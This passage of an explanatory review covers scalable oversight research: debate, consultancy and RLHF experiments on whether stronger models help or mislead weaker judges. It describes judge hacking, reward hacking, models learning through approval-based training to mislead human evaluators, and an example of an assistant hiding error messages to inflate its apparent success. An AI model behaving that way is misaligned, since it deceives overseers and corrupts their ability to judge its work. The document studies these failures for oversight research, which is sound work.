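# Whether stronger AI models help or mislead weaker human judges

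## How weaker judges grade stronger models

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight, roughly, as the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task at hand. An older definition, from 2016, concerns how to make good use of limited human attention. These are different problems, because a reviewer who has time to read every line of an answer may still not see that it is wrong.

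In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report that AI already writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, by the companies' own accounts. They expect the volume of such work to overwhelm human reviewers well before its difficulty does. They also write that no frontier developer has been documented using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Most of the evidence on how weaker judges grade stronger models therefore comes from experiments, usually on questions whose answers the experimenters already know.

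In these experiments, the judge is the person or weaker model that decides whether an answer is correct, or which of two answers is correct. The protocol is the set of rules for who argues, for which answer, in what order, and what the judge sees.

### Why human feedback runs short

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by whether a person can demonstrate them or judge the results. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image, and a model can learn these by imitation. A person cannot perform other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when a machine does them well. In a third group of tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. The person can still grade such an answer, but the grade is no longer a reliable guide to whether the answer is right.

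Medical advice is an example, which Bowman and colleagues take from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A large language model has been trained on far more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with a great deal of outdated and debunked work. People without medical training have no simple way to tell which of its advice is sound. To study this problem while experts can still check the outcome, Cotra proposed "sandwiching" experiments, in which the model is better at the task than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts supervise the model without expert help, and the experts grade the result at the end. Many studies simplify this by using an answer key instead of experts.

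### Training on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's opinions to train a model, in three steps that Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, use people's preferences between outputs to fit a reward model (a second network that scores each output), and then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring outputs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard formula for the probability that a person prefers output A to output B, which is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is the score. The probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 0 or 1 as the gap widens. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human raters with an AI judge. Lambert puts the 2026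 price of one piece of human preference data at about a dollar or more, against less than a cent for an AI's. His rule of thumb is that human feedback has high noise and low bias, and AI feedback the reverse.

A judge's consistent errors matter more than its random ones, because a model in training can learn to exploit them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time would rate it correct, and what score it gets from the automatic stand-in for that person. Training directly optimizes the stand-in's score. If rhetoric sways people, the stand-in has probably learned the same weakness from their ratings, and a model can then use rhetoric to raise its score. Judge hacking means raising the judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of by being right. It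 is a form of reward hacking, in which a trained system scores well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the model drifts far from its starting point, which limits the problem but doesn't remove the judge's errors.

### The QuALITY reading test

The best-known experiments on both sides of the question use the same reading test, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about long English texts, most of them science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and each question has four options. To find the difficult questions, the team gave one group of readers 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more to answer. A second group read the whole text without a time limit. The hard half of the dataset consists of questions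 that most of the timed readers got wrong. The team later tested new readers without a time limit, and their majority vote matched the answer key on 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones.

The unhurried readers also named the most tempting wrong option for each question, the "best distractor". Later experimenters kept only the correct answer and this distractor, so a random guess is right half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, withheld the story from the judge. Wen and colleagues showed their human evaluators the story but gave them only three minutes, far less time than it takes to read.

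### One question under four protocols

An invented question in the style of QuALITY shows how the main protocols work. In a long story, a ship's engineer disables the radio, and the question is why. Answer A is that she wants to keep the crew from learning that Earth has cancelled their mission. Answer B is that she wants to save power for the failing air supply. The early pages dwell on the power shortage, which makes B tempting. Only a conversation near the end shows that A is right.

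*The judge alone.* The judge sees the question and chooses between two answers without reading the story. This is close to guessing, and experimenters use it as a lower baseline for comparing the other setups. Some studies add an upper one by letting a judge read the story.

In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, and the judge may question it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced this arrangement as a baseline for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Experimenters usually assign the consultant its answer, and half the time they assign the wrong one. A consultant assigned answer B can quote three genuine passages about failing batteries, and the judge will never learn of the conversation near the end. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues say assigned consultancy simulates the worst case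 of RLHF, in which the feedback cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. They also examine open consultancy, where the model defends the answer it would have given anyway. This is closer to ordinary use, since a deployed model normally argues for its own answer.

In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers, and the judge picks one. In Khan and colleagues' version, the debaters wrote simultaneously for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument, and a tool marked which of their quotations appeared in the story. The debater for A can now quote the late conversation, and the debater for B has to explain it away. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Their scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they considered it an empirical question whether this is true in any given setting.

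The debate is a zero-sum game, so whatever helps one debater hurts the other. It can also be short, because each debater has a reason to go straight to the other's weakest point, and the judge needs to settle only that point. Nobody has to list every passage about the engineer. The debate is needed only during training. Afterwards, a model can state its answer without one, although developers may still choose to run a debate over it.

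*Proposer and critic.* In this format, the proposer gives a single answer, B, the critic examines it, and the judge decides whether it is correct. This suits mathematics and programming, where nobody supplies two candidate answers in advance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lets the critic agree or disagree with the proposer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the critic a higher reward when the proposer's is lower. It samples the judge's verdict eight times, and if six verdicts favour the proposer, the proposer's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The critic is therefore rewarded for persuading the judge that a correct answer is wrong, as well as for exposing a real mistake.

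### Four meanings of "stronger"

Researchers call a model stronger than its judge in at least four senses, and a result for one sense may not hold for the others.

A model may have access to a text that the judge lacks. Khan and colleagues created this gap by giving a story to their expert models but not to their non-expert judges, who were otherwise about as capable. They note that better access to information is only one way future models may surpass their supervisors.

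There may also be a capability gap, where the model reasons better than its judge from the same material. Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 by having Gemini 1.5 Pro argue before weaker models, including GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B, on questions in mathematics, logic and other subjects where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. A verified quotation is of little use to such a judge, which already has the material and needs help following the reasoning.

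Experimenters can also optimise a model's answers for persuasiveness as it produces them. Persuasiveness is how often a judge sides with a model, and experimenters can measure it without knowing the true answer. The usual technique is best-of-N, which samples N arguments from the model and keeps the one that a scorer rates most convincing. Khan and colleagues used values of N up to 16. The model itself does not change, so the chosen argument is always one that it might have written in a single attempt.

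Over many steps, reinforcement learning against a judge makes whatever the judge rewards more frequent, and habits that were rare at the start can become standard. In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge's weights stayed fixed throughout, so it could not learn from the times the model fooled it.

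Most debate studies have changed who can read a text, how capable the models are, or how much best-of-N sampling is used, while studies of feedback training have changed the training itself. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged this difference in 2024 by calling their tests a proxy for training. The theory behind debate predicts accurate supervision only after the debaters have finished learning from the judge's verdicts.

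### Three scores that can move apart

Judge accuracy is the share of the judge's decisions that are right. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts as correct. The trained model's accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct. The invented figures below describe 100 answers from a model before training and after two possible courses of training.

| | Before training | After course X | After course Y |
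|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Correct answers that the judge accepts | 40 | 54 | 36 |
| Wrong answers | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 20 | 32 | 18 |
| Total approval | 60% | 86% | 54% |
| Judge accuracy | 70% | 62% | 78% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 80% | 30% |
| Accuracy of the trained model | 50% | 60% | 40% |

Before training, the judge grades 70 of 100 answers correctly, accepting 40 that are right and rejecting 30 that are wrong. Course X produces a better model whose remaining mistakes are much harder to catch, while course Y produces a worse model whose mistakes are easier to see. Y would look better in a study that reported only judge accuracy. A user who wanted correct answers would prefer X, at least until one of its mistakes had serious consequences.

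The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a gap in the field. Debate research had made supervisors more accurate, but the goal is to train more accurate models. A judge's errors affect what the model learns, and some do more damage than others. Elasky and colleagues observe that a false positive teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas wrongly rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward.

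Comparing false positive rates before and after training can mislead, because an improved model may get only the hardest questions wrong, and a judge would struggle with those anyway. Wen and colleagues therefore compute the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Plain judge accuracy can also mislead, since a judge that approves every answer scores 90% when 90% of the answers are correct. Some newer studies instead use measures that give no credit for approving everything.

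### The two views

The optimistic view is that making competing debaters more capable helps the judge, because a stronger debater is better at exposing errors and a true answer contains fewer errors to expose. Khan and colleagues support this view with experiments in which judges found the right answer more often as the debaters became more persuasive.

The pessimistic view is that a model trained on approval learns to do whatever wins approval, including giving convincing wrong answers when the judge cannot tell that they are wrong. Wen and colleagues support this view with a study in which people accepted more of a model's wrong answers after RLHF than before.

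## The case that stronger debaters make judges more accurate

Irving and colleagues first made the optimistic case in 2018 as an argument about a game, before language models could hold a debate. Researchers tested parts of it in 2023 and 2024 on models that are now several generations old. The exact scores are mostly of historical interest, but whether they rose or fell as the debaters improved is still relevant.

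### Why skill might favour the truth

In an example from the 2018 paper, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening before Bob's answer would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason. If Bob hadn't known about expedited passports, he would have lost even if Bali was the better choice. The judge therefore needs both debaters to be good, and the debate should end only when neither can change the judge's mind with another statement.

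The argument that honesty wins this game rests on five premises:

- The debate is zero-sum, which developers can ensure through the rewards.
- Telling a lie is harder than refuting one. This is the central claim, and it is empirical.
- The judge can correctly settle the point on which the debate ends. This is also empirical. Irving and colleagues suggest that debate works above some threshold of judging ability, and they leave open whether people are above it.
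- The debaters are about equally strong. Otherwise the stronger one may tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute. Developers can arrange this by having a model debate a copy of itself.
- Training finds strategies close to the best ones. Self-play had produced very strong players of Go and chess, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explained why it should settle on the best play. They also describe a way it could fail: both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies, and one of them then lies successfully for a while.

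If all five hold, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Stronger debaters are better for the judge only if their ability to refute keeps pace with their ability to argue, a condition that *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) makes explicit. Whether this condition holds is also an empirical question. One known threat to it is the obfuscated argument, a chain of reasoning so long and complicated that the honest debater has no short rebuttal.

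Irving and colleagues also worked out how much a judge could learn from perfect debaters, by replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2^20 (about a million). Alice states the total and the number in the lower half of the range, which together determine the number in the upper half. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half must also be false, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it in the same way. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Bob can therefore expose any false total, and the judge only has to do some subtraction and test one number.

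In general, a judge of this kind can settle any problem in PSPACE if the debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows as a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. Without an opponent, the same judge can only check a proposed solution directly, which covers the problems in NP, a class researchers believe is smaller.

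But perfect play can require a lot of computation. Alice, for example, has to know the true count before the debate starts. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original scheme assumed that the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest debater that uses exponentially many.

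The 2018 paper contains one experiment, in which the judge was a small network that recognised handwritten digits from a few visible pixels. Two programs saw the whole image, named different digits, and took turns revealing pixels. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the programs chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Its win rate fell to 74.4% when the dishonest program did not have to name a digit in advance and so could adapt its claim. The programs could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. The best-known experiment with language models kept a version of that restriction.

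### Debates about a hidden story

In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the judge could not read the story, so a debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different plot. To prevent that, the quote tool marked a quotation as verified only if its words matched the story exactly, apart from punctuation and capital letters. The experimenters told judges to trust only verified quotations.

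Khan and colleagues also tested what the tool contributed. When a GPT-4-Turbo judge read arguments without quotations, its accuracy fell, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judge was more accurate when it read only quotations than when it read both, so the debaters' own words helped the wrong side on balance. The researchers kept the arguments because people find a debate more natural to read with them.

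Debate and consultancy had the same limit of 900 words, so a consultant could write twice as much per round as each debater. Without a common limit, debate might have done better just by giving the judge more to read. Model judges also tended to prefer longer arguments, even when they were worse.

To make the experts more persuasive, the team used best-of-16 sampling, which did not rely on the answer key. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy of the model, without access to the story, scored them. Each version was paired with a stock reply in which the opponent insisted on being right. The version that produced the highest confidence in the debater's answer went into the transcript.

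The team recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. It did not use their accuracy on the hard questions, because real supervisors may have no answer key. In the final test, the 21 judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
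| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

People judging debates scored close to what would be expected of readers who had the whole story. Their confidence was also a fair guide to whether they were right. In ordinary debates, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right. Letting judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference to their accuracy. This surprised the researchers, because questions should have let judges steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure of.

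The mistakes had different causes in the two protocols. In 67% of the debates that people misjudged, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its evidence badly, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. In 74% of the misjudged consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. More skill would help a debater find the missing passage, but it would also help a consultant defending the wrong answer avoid the key evidence.

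### Opposite slopes

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament of 20 debaters to see how judge accuracy changes as debaters improve. They built the debaters from four models (GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3), with different amounts of best-of-N sampling or with a critic that suggested improvements. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides so that neither gained from having the easier answers. The results gave each debater an Elo rating, a measure of relative strength used in chess. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. The judge found the right answer more often when the debaters had higher ratings. The same trend appeared with GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1 as judges, even though their preferences had not been used to select the arguments.

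With consultants, by contrast, judge accuracy fell as optimisation made them more persuasive. Their arguments for wrong answers improved more than their arguments for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that feedback training had already made the models good at arguing for right answers and poor at arguing for wrong ones, which left more room to improve the arguments for wrong answers.

Arithmetic also explains part of the difference. Half of the consultants defend the wrong answer, so the judge's accuracy is the average of the share of correct consultants believed and the share of incorrect consultants disbelieved. Suppose the judge believes 90% of the correct consultants and 60% of the incorrect ones. Accuracy is then (90 + 40) / 2, or 65%. If optimisation raises the shares believed to 95% and 85%, accuracy drops to (95 + 15) / 2, or 55%. If the judge believed every consultant, accuracy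 would be 50%. In a debate, the judge has to reject one side every time, so if both copies become equally more convincing, the effects cancel.

In consultancy, accuracy falls more steeply when the judge agrees more readily with the consultant. According to Arnesen and colleagues, the GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with Khan and colleagues' strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. If half the consultants argue for the wrong answer, a judge who agrees with 90% of all consultants must accept at least 80% of the wrong ones, so its accuracy cannot exceed 60%. Some of the decline therefore reflects an unusually agreeable judge, and accuracy might have fallen less with a more sceptical one.

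The evidence that judges become more accurate as debaters get stronger also has weaknesses. The choice of underlying model was the best predictor of persuasiveness, but a better model also reads the story better and picks better quotations. Arnesen and colleagues consider the direction of the trend ambiguous among the strongest debaters, those at GPT-4's level. The evidence from human judges is also coarser. In a separate test, people were less accurate when they judged debates between weaker models, but their accuracy was nearly the same for the two weaker debaters, whose ratings differed by 139 points. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that different things persuade people and models.

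Debaters assigned wrong answers may also not have argued as hard as they could. Models trained on human feedback often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, which made the judge's task trivial. Khan and colleagues rewrote their prompts to reduce this and chose the most tempting wrong answers so that the debaters would have something to argue, but some reluctance may have remained. They acknowledge that they do not know whether debate would work with models that are willing to deceive.

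### From ratings to accuracy

The tournament gave each debater two further ratings, one for when it defends the correct answer (C) and one for when it defends the wrong answer (W). If debater 1 is correct and debater 2 is wrong, the formula that Khan and colleagues use for the probability that the judge sides with debater 1 is

1 / (1 + 10^((W₂ − C₁)/400)).

This is the formula for preferences between two outputs in RLHF with a different scale. When a model debates a copy of itself, both ratings belong to the same model. The only quantity left is C − W, which is the truth advantage: how much more persuasive the model is when it is defending the correct answer. Writing T for it, judge accuracy becomes

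1 / (1 + 10^(−T/400)).

With no truth advantage, accuracy is 1/2, the same as guessing. With an advantage of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so accuracy is 1/1.56, or about 64%. With 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, so accuracy is about 76%. The 76% that GPT-4-Turbo achieved as a judge therefore corresponds to a truth advantage of roughly 200 points, and the 88% that people achieved corresponds to about 350.

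A debater's overall strength does not appear in the formula at all. The following invented debaters show why this matters.

| Debater | Rating with the correct answer | Rating with the wrong answer | Truth advantage | Judge accuracy against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50 | −50 | 100 | 64% |
| Stronger, equally on both sides | 250 | 150 | 100 | 64% |
| Stronger, mainly when correct | 300 | 100 | 200 | 76% |
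| Stronger, mainly when wrong | 210 | 190 | 20 | 53% |

The three stronger debaters have the same average rating, 200 points above the weak one. The judge is as accurate with the first as with the weak debater, more accurate with the second, and close to guessing with the third. Greater persuasiveness helps only if the truth advantage grows with it. Khan and colleagues found that it did on QuALITY questions, but the mathematics does not guarantee this for other questions or models.

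The formula also shows why the debaters need to be evenly matched. Suppose the weak debater in the table defends the correct answer against the third debater, which has twice the advantage when arguing for the truth but is defending the wrong answer here. Their ratings in these roles are 50 and 100, so the judge is right only 43% of the time.

### A measure that works without an opponent

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure, since a judge who believes everything still scores well if the model is usually right. They think a better test is whether the protocol gives the model a reason to be honest.

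Their alternative to accuracy is the agent score difference, log p(true) − log p(false). Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the model's answer when the model argues for the correct one, and p(false) is the probability when it argues for the wrong one. If the judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A positive difference means the judge is more likely to believe the model when it is honest. If the judge always believes the model, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, which reveals the problem that accuracy hid.

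In a debate between copies that write simultaneously, the judge sees the same transcript whichever copy is being scored, so p(false) is 1 − p(true). The agent score difference is then the logarithm of the judge's odds on the correct answer. The truth advantage in Elo points is also a logarithm of odds, but in base 10 and multiplied by 400. The two measures therefore carry nearly the same information for debate. A 76% probability on the correct answer corresponds to about 200 Elo points, or a score difference of about 1.15. The agent score difference, the newer measure, is useful because it also applies to protocols with only one speaker.

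In a small experiment on 100 grade-school arithmetic problems, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge and five versions of stronger agents, some with a calculator. They scored the results with a variant of the measure that avoids infinite values. Debate gave the largest incentive for honesty, and the incentive was larger when the debaters were more persuasive, as in the earlier work on stories.

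Surprisingly, the same upward trend appeared when a single model argued for one answer and the judge only read the argument. The trend disappeared in consultancy, where the judge could also question the model. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. If the first result holds up, a more persuasive model can sometimes help a judge reach the truth even without an opponent. But judges who read a single model's argument did no better overall than a judge who ignored the model's arguments. The questions were also grade-school arithmetic, and a judge can check much of that work unaided.

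### Training debaters to win

The upward trend under best-of-N sampling might not hold when debaters are trained with reinforcement learning, which can give a model new behaviors. Radhakrishnan (2023) was the first to test this, in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, using debaters based on Claude 2. The judge again could not see the QuALITY stories. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's, because earlier models had struggled to engage with an opponent over several rounds. The reward was the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers, positive for the winner and negative for the loser.

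The debaters became more persuasive, and best-of-N sampling added to the gain. But judge accuracy was not strongly related to the debaters' ratings. Accuracy fell when one debater was stronger than the other, as the Elo formula would predict. Training the judge on the correct answers at the same time clearly helped, raising its accuracy on new questions from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67% even after similar training, so the improvement came from reading debates better. Radhakrishnan thought the lack of a strong relation was most likely due to the models' limited ability, and did not regard this result as strong evidence against debate.

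Arnesen and colleagues obtained a clearer result a year later with a much smaller debater, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They first trained it on transcripts of earlier debates. Then they had it debate itself, writing two versions of its speech each turn, and continued the debate from both. They scored each version by the judge's confidence at the end and trained the debater to favor the higher-scoring one. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained to imitate human verdicts, because the ordinary version agreed with even untrained consultants 72% of the time.

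During this self-play training, the debater's expected win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy on 433 questions rose by 4 percentage points, a small gain but far larger than chance would explain. The judge had never trained on these debaters' transcripts, and the debaters' reward did not depend on the correct answer. Accuracy also rose on the harder questions, where the untrained debater would have picked the wrong side. Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive, with their win rate rising from 36% to about half, but their progress had no detectable relation to judge accuracy.

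During training, debaters almost doubled the number of words they quoted from the story. Consultants appeared to quote less, although this trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated their first. Arnesen and colleagues then showed the speeches to a different judge, GPT-4o, without any special training. The correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. Debaters had apparently learned to argue in ways that convince judges in general, while consultants had learned what convinced the judge they trained against. This early sign of judge hacking appeared only in consultants, who had no opponent to object to their arguments.

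But this result came from a small model trained briefly on a single reading task. Kenton and colleagues had found a weaker case for debate that same year on questions without a hidden text. The reinforcement learning experiments of 2026 tested whether the gain survives longer training.

### Both sides, or rebuttals?

In a debate, unlike in ordinary consultancy, the judge hears evidence for both answers, compares them directly, and reads the debaters' replies to each other. Arnesen and colleagues separated the effects of these differences with two intermediate protocols. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses a case for each answer separately, and the results are averaged. In double consultancy, the judge sees both cases together, but neither consultant has seen the other's.

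| Protocol | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, assessed separately | 72% |
| Double consultancy | A case for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | A case for each answer, with replies | 77% |

Judges are 9 points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy, and 7 of those points come before any rebuttal. Hearing a case for each answer adds 4 points, probably because the true answer usually has better evidence in the story. Reading the cases together adds another 3, since the judge can weigh one quotation against another.

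Even the last 2 points may not come from the rebuttals. Arnesen and colleagues also trained debaters for a single round, in which nobody can reply, and judges were as accurate with these debates as with two-round ones. Single-round debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge and differ only in how the speakers were trained. The judge was equally accurate with both at the start of training, but by the second half it was more accurate with the models that had trained against an opponent. Those models seem to have learned to present better evidence by competing.

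The other experiments are consistent with this. Khan and colleagues found that model judges did best after only one or two rounds, and that weaker judges became less accurate in longer debates. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no significant effect from adding turns.

These results support the claim that better debaters can help a judge, but not for the reason Irving and colleagues gave. In their theory, a lie fails because an opponent exposes it. In the experiments, the wrong answer mostly lost because the story contained less support for it. Weak rebuttals may partly explain this, since in about a quarter of the debates that people misjudged, the correct debater had failed to answer its opponent properly. The questions may also have been too easy to need rebuttals. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that the theory predicts a benefit from extra turns only on much harder problems,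 where no single argument or quotation can establish the answer.

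## The case that training on approval teaches models to mislead

In the debate experiments, a model usually had an opponent with a reason to expose its mistakes, but ordinary RLHF has no such opponent. The best-known evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead comes from Wen and colleagues' experiment with human evaluators, though a re-examination published in 2026 has weakened that evidence considerably. There is also a mathematical argument, as well as evidence from models trained on their users' reactions.

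### How approval can rise without correctness

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards: the true reward for being correct, the human reward for convincing a person with limited time, and the training reward from an automatic stand-in for a human judge. Developers want models to be correct, but they usually measure the human reward and optimise the training reward.

The share of answers that people approve depends on the model's accuracy (a), the rate at which people accept its correct answers (p), and the false positive rate (q):

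approval = a × p + (1 − a) × q.

Suppose a model is right half the time, and people accept 60% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 50%. If training raises the two acceptance rates to 70% and 65% without changing accuracy, approval rises to 67.5%. Anyone looking only at approval would think the model had improved a great deal, although it gives as many wrong answers as before. The harm comes from people accepting more of the wrong answers, since accepting more of the correct ones does no damage.

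Optimising the training reward doesn't necessarily raise the human reward, and in many well-known cases of reward hacking it didn't. A program that learned to play a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same target, and a summarising model earned high scores on an automatic measure with summaries that people could barely read. A person who looks at either result can see that something has gone wrong. Wen and colleagues point out that misleading people is harder than exploiting a formula, because the model is trained only on the stand-in's score, not on judgments from the people who will later evaluate it, so any trick it learns must also work on them.

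A model that learns to exploit a weakness in the reward model, which stands in for human judges, may also mislead people if they share that weakness. If they don't, the first human reader will probably notice the trick. Earlier studies had found that people overlook subtle errors and tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering to their own views.

### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

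In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem that formalizes one version of this worry. They consider an evaluator who reasons sensibly but does not see everything the AI system did. For example, someone who asks an assistant to install software may see only a log file.

If the evaluator sees everything, RLHF with unlimited comparisons can infer the value of every course of action from people's choices, up to a constant that doesn't affect which is best. This is possible because the formula for preferences links the probability of choosing one output over another to the difference in their values.

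With partial observation, the evaluator sees O(s) instead of the full course of events s. They form a belief B(s′ | O(s)) about each course of events s′ that might have produced what they saw, and they judge by the expected value under that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over every s′.

G is the true value and G_obs is the apparent value. If RLHF doesn't account for the difference, it learns G_obs and rewards whatever leads the evaluator to believe things went well.

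In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant has to install software and can suppress any error messages. The invented figures below show how the assistant can gain by hiding errors. In this illustration, half of all attempts succeed, and a hidden failure is slightly worse than a visible one because it is harder to repair. An evaluator who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant never tried.

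| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation succeeded | Success | 10 | 10 |
| It failed, with errors visible | An error | −6 | −6 |
| It failed, with errors hidden | Nothing | −7 | −0.7 |
| The assistant did not try | Nothing | 0 | −0.7 |

An assistant that leaves error messages on has an average true value of (10 − 6) / 2 = 2, and its apparent value is the same. An assistant that hides them has a true value of only (10 − 7) / 2 = 1.5, but an apparent value of (10 − 0.7) / 2 = 4.65. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors. To remove this incentive, an evaluator who sees an empty log would have to think a hidden failure was at least 86% likely.

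The theorem concerns two kinds of error. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the apparent value falls below the true value, or zero if it doesn't. Lang and colleagues use the term *deceptive inflation* for behaviour that raises both the average overestimation error and the apparent value, and *overjustification* for behaviour that lowers both the average underestimation error and the true value. Suppose that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, and that the behaviour with the highest apparent value and the truly best behaviour are each suboptimal by the other's standard. Then the behaviour that RLHF favours must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the truly best behaviour.

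The proof uses the fact that, for any behaviour, average apparent value minus average true value equals average overestimation error minus average underestimation error. Moving from the truly best behaviour to the one that looks best raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the difference grows. The difference can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. In the installation example, it grows from 0 to 3.15, entirely from overestimation.

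Overjustification is less sinister. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. An assistant might likewise fill the log with detail the user would rather not read, because the user assumes a silent assistant is idle. Making evaluators more suspicious is therefore not a simple fix, since a very suspicious evaluator can push a model from hiding its failures to wasting effort on showing its successes.

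The theorem compares against the best possible behaviour, which no real model achieves, so it does not show that a model becomes more misleading as training goes on, or that the effect is large. The result also assumes unlimited data and an evaluator whose choices follow consistently from their beliefs, although Lang and colleagues consider this assumption generous to RLHF. If the evaluator knew exactly how the assistant tends to behave and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would be the same.

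It may also be possible to correct for what the evaluator cannot see. In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF produced the wrong behaviour, a version that took the evaluator's beliefs into account produced the right behaviour in three of them. But this version was given an exact description of those beliefs, which nobody has for real people.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, an overestimate is a false positive, the quantity that Wen and colleagues measured with human evaluators.

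### The experiment with human evaluators

Earlier studies of misleading models often tried to produce them, by telling a model to deceive or by designing a reward that encouraged cheating. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether models would also learn to mislead without researchers intending it, under what they described as a standard RLHF pipeline.

For the reading task, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to choose one of two answers to a QuALITY question and write an argument for it. They first trained it to imitate answers and arguments from an earlier debate study, then applied reinforcement learning. They tried two reward models. The task-specific one learned to predict the verdicts of human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people pick the better of two chatbots' replies.

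The second task was programming, with a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder. The problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic puzzles with about 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all. In a pilot study, people checking such programs wrote only 2.4 simple tests on average. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. This measure correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.49 for true correctness and 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

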